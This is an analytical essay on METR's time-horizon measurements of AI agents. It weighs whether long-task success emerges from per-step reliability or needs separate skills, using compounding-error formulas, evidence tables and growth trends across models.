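# Do Long Tasks Need Separate Skills? Evidence That Would Distinguish the Two Hypotheses About AI Agents

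## Time horizons and the two explanations of long-task competence

An AI agent is a program that carries out tasks by running commands, editing files, looking things up and reading the results. A language model, which has learned to predict and produce text, makes the decisions. The longer a task takes a human expert, the less often a given agent completes it, and researchers have two main explanations for this. One is that long tasks require separate skills, such as keeping track of a changing situation or recovering from a bad decision, which practice on short tasks does not teach. The other is that a long task is just many short steps, and an agent that does each step reliably enough will finish the task without learning anything further.

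A model by itself only produces text. The scaffold, the software around the model, turns that text into action by supplying tools and memory, and sometimes planning prompts, checks and retries. In AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, a podcast interview recorded in September 2025, Rein described the usual arrangement as a loop. The model receives its instructions and the state of the computer, works out what to do, takes an action, receives the result and repeats the process. A step is one turn of this loop, or more loosely any small piece of work that someone could set as a separate task. Some scaffolds make the model propose several actions, review them and pick the best. Because the same model can perform differently in different scaffolds, "agent" means the model and its scaffold together.

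Most recent agents run on models that have gone through reasoning training, a form of reinforcement learning that teaches a model to work through a problem in intermediate text before answering or acting. The model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to success, so the method needs a way to tell success from failure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), it has driven gains in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer, but is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. Short problems also take less work to write, and the same amount of computing allows more attempts at them. Models have therefore probably practised far more on short tasks than on long ones, which both sides of the dispute can accept.

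### How METR measures a time horizon

METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), the nonprofit where Rein works, measured the decline. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) uses 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as picking the shell script out of four file names, take seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, writing code for a graphics chip to speed up a trading simulator takes eight hours, and the longest task takes 30 hours.

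The researchers timed skilled professionals, who had about five years' experience on average, on most of these tasks. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, which one very slow worker cannot dominate. Failed attempts do not count, because people fail for reasons that have little to do with the task, such as boredom or never having used a tool it requires. The researchers had no usable timings for 21 tasks, so they estimated those lengths themselves.

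Each agent then attempted each task about eight times, and every attempt counted as a pass or a fail. To these results Kwa and colleagues fitted a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from near-certain success on very short tasks to near-certain failure on very long ones:

P(success) = σ(β × (log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The variable t is the human time for the task, and the fitting procedure finds h and β separately for each agent. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and the predicted success rate is 50%. So h is the time horizon, the length of task, in human expert working time, at which the agent succeeds half the time. The slope β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. For an agent with a horizon of two hours and a β of 1, the curve gives 80% success on half-hour tasks and 20% on eight-hour ones. Real agents were slightly less dependable, with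 80% horizons four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the horizon as a measure of difficulty. A two-hour horizon does not mean that the agent can work unattended for two hours, although people often read it that way. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people, partly because they take fewer actions. For example, an agent often writes code in one go that a person would write bit by bit.

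The horizon also doesn't count steps, since a task can take a human hours because it has many steps or because a few steps need rare knowledge. Rein told AXRP that agents take something like 10 to 50 actions on the longer tasks, with a lot of reasoning before each. He described the number of actions as one intuition for what METR is trying to measure, and said it was hard to pin down. One of METR's hardest tasks is to break a modified version of an old hashing algorithm (a function that reduces data to a short fingerprint) by finding two inputs with the same fingerprint. Much of the difficulty is knowing which published attack to adapt.

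Difficulty for an AI does not rise steadily with the logarithm of human time. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recomputed the horizons of 26 AIs without that assumption and found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. Task length also depends on who is timed. On a small set of METR's own software fixes, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. The agents' results matched the contractors' times better, so a two-hour task is best thought of as one that takes a competent newcomer two hours.

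Tasks of the same length can also differ greatly in difficulty for an agent. GPT-5, an OpenAI model, had a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. METR found that among tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded at roughly a third, always failed at another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. Random slips alone would not produce that split if all the tasks had similar numbers of similarly hard steps. Something about particular tasks makes the agent fail every time, and length is at best a proxy for it.

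### A long task and a list of short ones

METR does not count work as a long task if it splits trivially into independent pieces. If an agent solves 1,000 mathematics problems that would each take an expert an hour, METR treats this as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, since the problems could be divided among 1,000 people. Searching ten million words for a single fact is excluded for the same reason. METR's example of a long task is debugging a complicated system in which each fix exposes a new problem that only someone who knows what has already failed can understand.

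Some jobs fall between these extremes. A relay team could do them, with each worker putting in an hour and leaving a short note for the next. A worker in the middle has to judge, without seeing the finished project, which facts the next person will need and which can safely be left out. That judgment may be the hardest part of the job, so the job may be more than a chain of short tasks.

### The two hypotheses

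Take an online shop that wants to replace the software that handles its payments, a job of about a week for a good engineer.

The emergent-competence hypothesis is the view that success on long tasks follows from general ability and reliability on short steps, with no further skill to be learned separately. On this view, the engineer's week consists of short tasks, such as reading a file, writing a function, or working out what an error message means. Even work that seems peculiar to long projects can be divided this way. Writing down why you chose a data format takes two minutes, and rereading the note on Thursday takes less. A model with enough general ability should judge whether to abandon an approach about as well as it answers other questions of that difficulty. A weak agent fails at the project because it has hundreds of these things to get right and gets a few of them wrong. If errors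 are independent and any one of them is fatal, an agent that errs a tenth as often will get about ten times as far.

The separate-skills hypothesis holds that long tasks require abilities that short tasks do not exercise and that short-task improvement does not supply. Suppose an engineer working on a payment system decides on Monday to record each refund as a negative payment, which is a reasonable choice. On Thursday the tax report comes out wrong because of it, and then the customer emails do too. Each problem can be patched quickly. An agent could make every one of these repairs flawlessly and still finish the week with a system that nobody can maintain, because no one connected Thursday's bug with Monday's decision and reconsidered that decision. Short tasks do not train this ability because they end before an early decision can cause problems days later. By Thursday, much of what the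 engineer knows about the project also exists nowhere else, so an agent doing the same work could not have learned it in training. It would have to carry that knowledge in its context (the text the model can take in at one time) or in notes it had written earlier.

In the real project, nobody asks the model whether a bug comes from an earlier design choice, so the model has to think of the question itself. A defender of emergent competence will reply that this is itself a short question, which a good model will answer correctly. That may be true once the question is asked, but it is unclear whether thinking to ask it is part of general ability or something that only long work teaches. It would be a mistake to settle this by definition, by counting every useful habit as a short step or every long project as proof of a special skill.

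### Five reasons why longer tasks may be harder

At least five mechanisms could make longer tasks harder for current models, and they do not all favour the same hypothesis.

Longer tasks may demand more judgment. A one-minute coding job has a right answer, but an eight-hour job involves design taste, and a month-long one usually means dealing with the people who wanted the work done. Kwa and colleagues scored their tasks on 16 signs of "messiness", such as novelty or a changing environment, and found that agents did worse on messier tasks of the same length. Newsroom America reports that in METR's newer tests, models had to design AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the results useful. This favours separate skills. But in the same tests, models also fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments, which need not take long. Training on work that is checked automatically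 may leave models with poor judgment on tasks of every length, and long tasks may just expose it more often.

Longer tasks may also need narrower expertise. METR's rule against divisible tasks could contribute to this, because work that takes many hours and cannot be divided among people is often specialist work, as with the hashing problem. If models fail long tasks because they lack specialist knowledge, more general ability should fix the problem, which is consistent with emergent competence. Missing knowledge seems a weak explanation for failures on METR's suite, since models know a lot about programming and machine learning, but it could matter more for work in the wider economy.

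The simplest mechanism is random failure, in which more steps give more chances to make a mistake. This is the purest form of the emergent-competence hypothesis, and it must partly explain why both people and machines fail at long tasks. But a single fixed failure rate per unit of human time is too simple, because the time a person needs for a task is not proportional to the number of steps an agent takes. The same model can also have very different time horizons in different fields, so the rate would at least have to vary by field.

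Long runs are also unfamiliar to models. Models learn mostly from human text and fairly short exercises, but a run of many hours surrounds them with their own output. Researchers call this kind of mismatch distribution shift. One form of it is self-conditioning, a model's tendency to make more errors after seeing its own earlier errors in its context. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* reports that accuracy per step falls as the number of steps grows, partly because of self-conditioning, and that making models larger does not eliminate self-conditioning, though letting them think before they act reduces it. The fall in accuracy counts against the idea that a long task is no harder than its individual steps. The emergent-competence hypothesis could still be right if models can learn to think in this way from short problems.

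The last mechanism is poor management of time and resources, and it fits the separate-skills hypothesis best. An agent can write a simple function in one pass, but to get the best score from eight hours of machine-learning experiments, it must decide how to spend the remaining time and computing power and when to abandon an approach. Current models often misjudge how long their work takes and put more effort into failing approaches. Five-minute tasks give them little opportunity to learn to manage these decisions better.

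Few researchers hold either hypothesis in its pure form. Kwa and colleagues attribute the growth in horizons mainly to greater reliability and better adaptation to mistakes, logical reasoning and tool use, a list that partly fits each hypothesis. Rein leans towards the separate-skills hypothesis. He told AXRP that METR wants to factor out expertise and get closer to "agency", to explain how models can solve olympiad mathematics and still fail at errands, though he called this speculative. A participant in a discussion on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, leaned the other way, guessing with little confidence that most tasks would break down into eight-hour tasks.

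### Why the answer matters beyond a day's work

METR can measure how often agents succeed at tasks of a few hours, but not reliably at tasks longer than about a day. Its suite has about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours, according to *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (METR, 2026), and METR warns that horizons above 16 hours are unreliable on it. Cotra (2026) pointed out in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that when Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 reached a horizon of about 12 hours early in 2026, the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds much longer tasks, but its title also describes these capabilities as harder to measure.

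The growth trend is more certain than the time horizon of any single model. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis by the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026), found that doubling times changed by less than 10% under every treatment of the uncertain human task times, while a systematic error in those times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3. People are tempted to extrapolate the trend because it is so steady. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, calling METR's benchmark the best available "for extrapolating to very capable AIs". A naive extrapolation by Kwa and colleagues gives a horizon of one working month (167 hours) between mid-2028 and mid-2031.

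Whether that calculation is meaningful depends on what limits agents on tasks that take a week or a month. If emergent competence is right, the limit is the same as on hour-long tasks, and the trend line may even be too low, because an agent that can finish eight-hour pieces and fit them together could handle well-specified projects of almost any length. Its horizon would then rise sharply. If long projects need separate skills, success at tasks of up to a day is much weaker evidence about month-long tasks, because a different weakness may become the limit somewhere in between. Horizons could then stall, or they could keep rising on schedule if developers build enough long training tasks. The pace would depend on that slow and expensive work, and progress on short steps would no longer predict it.

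## What each hypothesis predicts

One equation can hold both hypotheses. Take a task that consists of a chain of steps, each of which needs the result of the step before, and let s_j be the probability that an agent's work is still correct after step j. Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025), in *h1*, a paper on training models to reason through longer problems, write this probability as

s_j = p · σ_j · s_(j−1), with s_0 = 1

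Here p is step reliability, the probability that the agent does a step correctly when that step comes alone. The other factor, σ_j, is length-dependent reliability, the probability that the agent does step j of a chain correctly after getting all earlier steps right, divided by p. It is 1 at the first step by definition, and it stays at 1 if chaining adds no difficulty. If an agent gets 95% of questions right when they come alone, but only 90% when they come tenth in a chain after nine correct answers, then σ_10 is 0.90/0.95, or about 0.95.

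The simplest form of the emergent-competence hypothesis sets σ_j to 1 at every step, so p alone determines how far an agent gets. The separate-skills hypothesis allows σ_j to fall below 1 and to change for reasons unrelated to p. Motwani and colleagues favour the separate-skills hypothesis, and suggest that training on single problems cannot teach a model to track intermediate values and manage the state of a longer calculation. If so, accuracy could collapse on long chains even when p is close to 1.

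### How far reliable steps can take an agent

If σ_j is 1 throughout, the chance of getting through n steps is p multiplied by itself n times, or p^n. The horizon H is the number of steps at which this chance is one half:

p^H = 0.5, so H = ln(0.5) / ln(p)

An agent with p = 0.99 has a horizon of about 69 steps, and one with p = 0.999 has a horizon of about 693. When p is high, H is roughly 0.69 / (1 − p).

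*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* derives the same formula by assuming that p is the same at every step, that errors are independent, and that the agent never corrects a mistake. Under this formula, p has to rise from 0.50 to 0.71, 0.84, 0.92 and 0.96 for the horizon to double from 1 step to 2, 4, 8 and 16. If those doublings come at regular intervals, the horizon grows exponentially while the gains in p keep shrinking, so progress would appear to be slowing on a test of single steps.

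Now let σ_j be 0.99 throughout. The agent's chance of getting each step right is then 0.99p, and the horizon becomes ln(0.5) / ln(0.99p).

| Step reliability (p) | Horizon if σ_j = 1 | Horizon if σ_j = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 69 steps | 34 steps |
| 0.999 | 693 steps | 63 steps |
| 0.9999 | 6,931 steps | 68 steps |
| 1 | no limit | 69 steps |

(Strictly, σ_1 is always 1, which adds at most one step to the right-hand column.)

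An agent that never failed an isolated step would still have a horizon of only 69 steps. A constant σ_j is a fairly mild case. If σ_j starts at 1 and drops by 0.0001 with each step, an agent with perfect p reaches even odds of failure after about 118 steps. *AGI both does and doesn't have an infinite time horizon* points out that no agent can have an infinite horizon while it has any chance of making an unrecoverable error, so the emergent view also implies a limit. Any improvement in p raises that limit, but not the one σ_j imposes.

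These horizons count steps, while METR's time horizon counts hours of human work. The formula can therefore give how fast a horizon should grow as p improves, but not its length in hours.

### What else can move σ_j

σ_j does not prove that a skill is missing, even if it is below 1, or that no separate skills are at work, even if it is 1.

Long tasks may contain harder steps, which the agent would fail even on their own. If researchers estimate p from easy short tasks and apply it to these long ones, they will find a shortfall and wrongly attribute it to length. The comparison is fair only if the steps they test alone are the same ones that occur in the chain.

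The equation also treats every error as final. For this reason, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, call the p^n calculation only a baseline and work out a version in which agents can recover. At each step, a clean run has a 3% chance of picking up an error, and a run that contains an error has a 5% chance of failing permanently. About 10% of runs survive 100 steps if the agent never repairs anything, and about 60% survive if it has a 25% chance per step of repairing the error. These percentages are illustrative. Recovery is one of the main candidates for a separate skill, and in this example it raises the survival rate well above p^n, as if σ_j were greater than 1. An agent that gets distracted on long tasks but also repairs its errors could therefore have a σ_j near 1, because the two effects offset each other.

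An agent can also beat p^n for less interesting reasons. *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on chains of up to 20 subtasks in simulated business software. Based on the success rates on single subtasks, 41% of the 20-subtask runs would have succeeded if errors were independent (excluding the groups of chains with tasks that no model passed). In fact 74% succeeded, which corresponds to an average σ_j of about 1.03. But the grader checked only the final subtask and the earlier ones it depended on, and successful runs typically took only 14 calls to complete 20 nominal subtasks. Models that could handle the start of a chain also tended to handle the rest, so failures were concentrated in particular chains.

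Bunching can have a large effect by itself. If an agent never fails a step in half of its tasks and fails 2% of steps in the other half, its average p is 0.99. With a p of 0.99 on every task, it would complete 37% of 100-step tasks, but this agent will complete 57% of them.

### Predictions for four kinds of evidence

The table lists what follows if σ_j = 1 and what follows if σ_j is below 1 and independent of p. Each cell also gives a result that would count against the hypothesis.

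| Evidence | Emergent competence | Separate skills |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon trends | The horizon lengthens in proportion as the error rate on single steps falls. *Against:* horizons stall while p keeps improving. | Gains in p lengthen the horizon less and less unless σ_j improves too. *Against:* horizons keep pace with p over several doublings, without training on long tasks. |
| Error types | Long runs contain the same errors as single steps, at the same rate per step. *Against:* agents fail in mid-run at steps they get right alone, given the same information. | Agents lose track of constraints, leave mistakes unrepaired or misspend effort, at steps they can do alone. *Against:* the steps that go wrong in long runs go wrong just as often alone. |
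| Training transfer | Training on short tasks raises long-task success by as much as the gain in p implies. *Against:* p rises and long-task success does not follow. | Short-task training leaves σ_j where it was, and training on long chains of easy steps raises it. *Against:* short-task training alone brings σ_j up to 1. |
| Scaffold sensitivity | A scaffold helps with long tasks only as far as it makes single steps more reliable. *Against:* notes or progress checks lengthen the horizon and leave p unchanged. | Scaffolds that keep track of state or prompt recovery help far more with long tasks than with short ones. *Against:* such scaffolds help with long tasks no more than their effect on p implies. |
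| Success falls with length (cannot decide) | Predicts this. *Against:* equal success at every length. | Predicts this. *Against:* equal success at every length. |
| Horizons grow exponentially (cannot decide) | Predicts this if errors on single steps fall exponentially. *Against:* they do so and horizons grow more slowly. | Predicts this if developers improve long-task skills at the same pace. *Against:* horizons grow at that pace while σ_j stays below 1 and fixed. |

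Exponential growth in the horizon H fits both hypotheses. When p and σ_j are both close to 1, H is roughly 0.69 / [(1 − p) + (1 − σ_j)], so it doubles whenever the sum in the denominator halves. Developers could halve that sum by making single steps more reliable, training long-task skills, or doing some of each. If long tasks need only a limited number of skills, growth might even accelerate as models acquire the last of them. A chart of horizons over time can't distinguish these cases unless someone also measures p in the same models.

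An agent that gets 95% of its tool calls right will make 20 correct calls in a row only 36% of the time, even with σ_j at 1 throughout. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of agent failures, reports that agents which get most of their individual tool calls right often fail the whole task, and treats this as a sign that small skills do not add up to large ones. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* similarly remarks that agents seem to struggle more with stringing actions together than with single steps. Compounding errors could produce both observations even if long tasks need no separate skills. To learn from a failure, researchers have to take the step that went wrong, give it to the agent by itself with all the information it needs, and measure how often it still fails. They would also have to allow for self-conditioning on earlier errors.

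Training experiments give cleaner evidence because researchers choose what the model practises on. In *State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer* (2026), a model with 1.7 billion parameters practised only on four-step workflows. It then completed all 20 test tasks of that length, 5 out of 20 with eight steps, and none with sixteen. A perfect score at four steps is plausible with a true success rate as low as about 86%, but even that rate would imply 74% at eight steps and 55% at sixteen under p^n. Another model of the same size completed 17 out of 20 sixteen-step tasks after practising on tasks of that length, so the first model did not fail simply because it was too small. But the first model may have learned the four-step pattern by rote, and the paper's 27-billion-parameter model was not given the same transfer test.

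Evidence from scaffolds is harder to interpret. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026), which presents a scaffold that audits progress during a task, concludes that performance on long tasks depends on how the scaffold represents, verifies and carries forward the state of the task, as well as on the model's own ability. The separate-skills hypothesis predicts this. But a scaffold that catches nine out of ten errors at every step raises p from 0.99 to 0.999, which makes the horizon ten times longer with no change in σ_j. A longer horizon therefore favours separate skills only if success on single steps stays about the same. Even then, the scaffold may be compensating for a short context. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, distinguishes the number of steps in a task from the amount of text a model can attend to at once, and notes that a scaffold can get a long task through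 a short context by summarising heavily.

### How much a result should count

A result favors one hypothesis to the extent that it is more likely under that hypothesis than under the other. Suppose you think short-task training has a 60% chance of leaving long-task success flat if long tasks need separate skills, and a 10% chance if they do not. If you started out thinking the two hypotheses equally likely, a flat result should make you think separate skills six times as likely as the alternative. If you gave steady exponential growth an 80% chance under one hypothesis and a 70% chance under the other, seeing it should barely change your view. Success is almost certain to fall with task length under both hypotheses, so that fall is almost no evidence for either, however many benchmarks reproduce it.

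These probabilities are judgements, and people will disagree about them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Inductive Logic* points out that when there is no agreed set, the rule still applies to each person's own probabilities. A worse problem is that hypotheses can change to fit the results. *Why the Law of Likelihood is bankrupt* (2014), a blog post that attacks this way of measuring evidence, lists "maximally likely alternatives" first among its objections. If you can design a hypothesis after seeing the data, you can always make the data as likely as possible under it, and so beat any rival whose predictions could have failed.

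Defenders of either hypothesis could easily explain away contrary results. If σ_j is below 1, a defender of emergent competence can reply that the model was not yet capable enough. If short-task training improves long-task success, a defender of separate skills can reply that the short tasks must have exercised those skills after all. Both replies may be true, but each side needs to state in advance which results would count against its hypothesis.

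### Strong and flexible versions

The strong emergent view, with σ_j fixed at 1, is probably too simple to be worth much effort refuting. In a more flexible version, long tasks do call for planning and error recovery, and weak models are bad at both, but models get better at both by becoming more capable in general. A model that can diagnose a bug well enough to fix it may also be able to recognize that its last three attempts failed for the same reason. On this view, σ_j starts below 1 and rises with p, without any training on long tasks.

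One version of the separate-skills hypothesis is also too strong. In what they call a simplified model, Motwani and colleagues assume, for a proof about training efficiency, that training on chains shorter than j cannot change σ_j at all. Taken literally, this means every length requires a new skill, but it is hard to believe that a model that can keep track of 40 intermediate results needs a new skill to keep track of a 41st. More plausibly, a few skills apply at many lengths and general ability helps with all of them, but experience with long tasks adds something that general ability does not.

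The flexible versions disagree on quite a narrow point. Both sides can accept that p depends on general ability, g. They differ on whether σ_j depends on g alone, as the emergent view holds, or also on experience of long tasks, e, as the separate-skills view holds.

Benchmark scores of released models give some weak support for a single underlying ability. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed the scores of 156 models on ten benchmarks and found that one factor accounted for 75% of the variance. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* also found one large component, plus a second of borderline significance that its author at first interpreted as being good at agentic tasks and bad at vision and perhaps mathematics. This evidence is weak because a company with more money and better researchers will probably do more training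 on both short and long tasks. Its models will then have a higher p and a higher σ_j, even if no short task ever taught a long-task skill.

Tests on very short chains give mixed results. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) measured how often models failed a combined problem after solving every part of it separately. Among Llama 3 models, this rate fell from 72% at 1 billion parameters to 39% at 405 billion, with no improvement between 70 billion and 405 billion. It was 49% for GPT-4o and 18% for o4-mini, an OpenAI model of the same generation with reasoning training. These results are roughly what the flexible emergent view predicts. In *AgentCoMa* (2025), however, each problem combines a commonsense step with a mathematical one, and the gap between solving the parts and solving the whole averaged 29% and was as large for reasoning models as for others. Non-expert humans showed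 almost no gap. Today's models are much stronger, so these results are more useful for showing that σ_j need not rise with ability in every kind of chain than for estimating its current value.

### Moving σ_j and p separately

If one ability drives both p and σ_j, they have to change together. The flexible views therefore differ on whether anyone can change σ_j while holding p fixed, or raise p without changing σ_j.

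Psychologists have long used this kind of test to decide whether two tasks draw on one mental process or two. *A theory of visibility measures in the dissociation paradigm* gives a short proof of the principle, which applies to AI models with little change. Suppose we train one copy of a model on short tasks and another on long chains of easy steps, and the first copy ends up with the higher p while the second ends up with the higher σ_j. If both quantities rose with a single ability, the first copy would need to have both more and less of that ability than the second, which is impossible.

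Finding that σ_j differs while p looks the same is much less conclusive. *Evidence for a multidimensional account of cognitive and affective theory of mind*, a study of how people understand other minds, argues that a factor which affects one measure but not another is neither necessary nor sufficient evidence for two abilities. One reason for caution with language models is that a test can miss a difference in p. In 1,000 isolated steps, a model with p = 0.999 makes one error on average and a model with p = 0.9995 makes half an error, so a test of that size could not tell them apart, although the second model's horizon is twice as long. *Not All LLM Reasoners Are Created Equal* (2024) may illustrate the problem. It joined pairs of school mathematics problems so that the answer to one became a number in the other, and found that cheaper models did much worse on the pairs than expensive ones,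 despite similar scores on the original problems. This could be a difference in σ_2 at equal p, or the original test may have been too easy to reveal a difference in p.

Models that swap places between short and long tasks are better evidence. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) tested ten open models on 396 tasks and found that GLM-4.5 Air fell from first place on short tasks to fourth on very long ones, while Llama 3.3 70B rose from fifth to third or fourth. If the short and long tasks were otherwise alike and the differences were larger than chance, this would count heavily against a single ability. But the same paper also suggests how the emergent view could explain the result. Two of its best models broke down most often on very long tasks, apparently because they tried more ambitious strategies, which could spiral out of control. More ability might therefore worsen σ_j before improving it. *State-trace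 analysis meets personality measurement* makes the general point that when one measure rises and another falls, either there is more than one underlying variable or the measures don't always improve with the variable behind them.

Repeating the comparison under another condition would make that explanation harder to defend. *How to test cognitive theory with fMRI* (2014) recommends adding a third factor to designs of this kind, because a single-process explanation may then have to assume that the relationship reverses direction twice. For language models, the third factor could be size. If short and long training have opposite effects on p and σ_j in both a small and a large model, it would be difficult to attribute the result to a temporary dip in σ_j as the models improve.

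The reverse test, raising p through short tasks alone, gives numerical predictions. An agent whose p and σ_j are both 0.99 has a horizon of 34 steps. If short-task training raises p to 0.999 but σ_j stays at 0.99, the horizon will reach 63 steps. If general ability reduces both kinds of error equally, σ_j will also rise to 0.999, and the horizon will reach about 346 steps.

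## Growth of the time horizon across successive models

In early 2023, the best AI agents completed about half of the software tasks that take a human expert four minutes. By late 2026, they completed half of those that take a working week. Both hypotheses are consistent with growth, so changes in its pace, and the absence of changes that people expected, are more useful evidence.

### From seven months to less than four

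Kwa and colleagues found that the time horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and suspected that growth had sped up in 2024. METR (2026) updated the estimate in January using a revised task suite, Time Horizon 1.1, which has 31 tasks of eight hours or more instead of 14. The doubling time since 2019 was similar, at 196 days, although the points fit a straight line slightly less well. The doubling time was 131 days when measured from 2023, with a confidence interval of 107 to 161, and 89 days when measured from 2024.

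Some of this speed-up comes from the change in tasks. On the old suite, the time horizon doubled every 165 days from 2023 onward. On the new suite, the measured horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57% while GPT-5's rose by 55%, which makes the trend steeper even though the models are the same. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty.

The latest estimate comes from the update that Kinniment and colleagues published on 20 November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports a doubling time of roughly 3.6 months (about 110 days) and a horizon of about a working week for recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. This rate is slower than the 89-day doubling but nearly twice as fast as the original trend.

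The table shows how wide the interval is around each model's estimate. The last row is the estimate Cotra discussed, and the others come from Time Horizon 1.1.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
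| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

The lengths of long tasks are also the least certain. METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 long tasks and estimated the rest, and Faisal reports that most human times in the November suite are estimates too. In a reanalysis, ErnestScribbler found the doubling time robust but noted that it could still be biased if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people. Those tasks would then look shorter than they should, and the horizon would have grown faster than the chart shows.

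Growth since early 2025 looks fairly steady. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.5 came out nine months apart, and the horizon doubled 2.4 times between them, or once every 3.7 months. If a working week is 40 hours, it then doubled another 2.9 times in the 10 to 12 months to autumn 2026, or once every 3.4 to 4.1 months. But this pattern depends heavily on the estimate for Opus 4.5. If its true horizon was at the bottom of its interval, growth sped up from one doubling every 6 months to one every 3 months. If it was at the top, growth slowed from one doubling every 2.5 months to one every 6 or 7 months. The data rule out a return to the old seven-month doubling time over the whole period, but they aren't precise enough to show a slight speedup or slowdown.

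Forecasts that relied on the earlier growth rate were too low. In January 2026, Cotra expected a time horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year, and had already raised that number because growth might have sped up. Opus 4.6 reached half of it within weeks, and the November figure is close to Cotra's 80th-percentile estimate of 40 hours.

### What reasoning training changed

The faster growth began around September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview, its first model with reasoning training. A comparison of two OpenAI models suggests that this training contributed to the faster growth. On the new suite, METR estimated a time horizon of 5 minutes for GPT-4o, which had no reasoning training, and about two hours for o3, which had a lot of it. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that the two models had roughly the same pretraining loss, a measure of how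 badly a model predicts unseen text before any reinforcement learning. Yet GPT-4o's general capability score was 127 and o3's was 149, and Lorica attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning.

The time horizon grew about 24-fold with hardly any change in what the model had learned from text. A defender of separate skills can say that reinforcement learning taught o3 to work through a long problem by checking intermediate results, noticing dead ends and going back. Ordinary text contains little of this, because authors usually publish the solution without the failed attempts. Someone who favors emergent competence can say that o3 simply gets each step right more often, and that small gains in reliability compound.

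Under the compounding account, a horizon 24 times as long requires an error rate per step 24 times lower, if errors are independent and final. For example, if GPT-4o gets 5% of steps wrong when each is tested alone, then o3, with a horizon 24 times as long, should get about 0.2% wrong, or 2 steps in 1,000 instead of 50. If o3 got 20 in 1,000 wrong, step reliability would explain a horizon 2.5 times as long, and something that matters only in long runs would have to explain the remaining factor of nearly ten. The test also requires counting steps, because a task that takes a person 24 times as long may not take an agent 24 times as many actions.

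Two models with equal scores on short tasks and unequal horizons would be even better evidence. The 80% horizons in METR's published figures can't reliably identify such pairs, because they don't measure reliability on short work separately. METR (2026) explains in a note on the limits of its method that the fitted curve has only two parameters, so the 80% and 50% horizons are not independent estimates. Getting better at very hard tasks can even lower a model's 80% horizon, because the curve has to flatten to fit the new successes. Researchers need the raw scores on short tasks, and short tasks hard enough that good models still fail some of them. Comparing one model with reasoning switched on and off would remove most of the other differences between releases.

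The 24-fold gain is also less impressive than it looks, because Fithian found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes differ little in difficulty, and the step from GPT-4o to o3 crosses most of that range. A modest improvement of any kind could have carried a model from 5 minutes to 30. This probably explains some of the apparent acceleration in 2024, when the best models were passing through the same range. It cannot explain the growth after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, when the time horizon started at an hour and doubled every three or four months.

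METR researchers have since proposed a more specific account of what reinforcement learning adds. Their note, as described in Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), suggests that models differ in how well they use additional output, and that improving this can raise benchmark scores while pretraining loss barely changes. Models could use more output well by thinking harder about each step, which would raise p, or by keeping a long line of work coherent, which would raise σ_j. I expect some of each, but the published scores do not separate them.

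### Faster pretraining as a rival cause

Pretraining has changed as well as reasoning training. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports the pretraining losses of 13 OpenAI models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) analyses these data for METR. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. If better pretraining makes a model better at everything, it could lengthen horizons without anyone teaching long-task skills.

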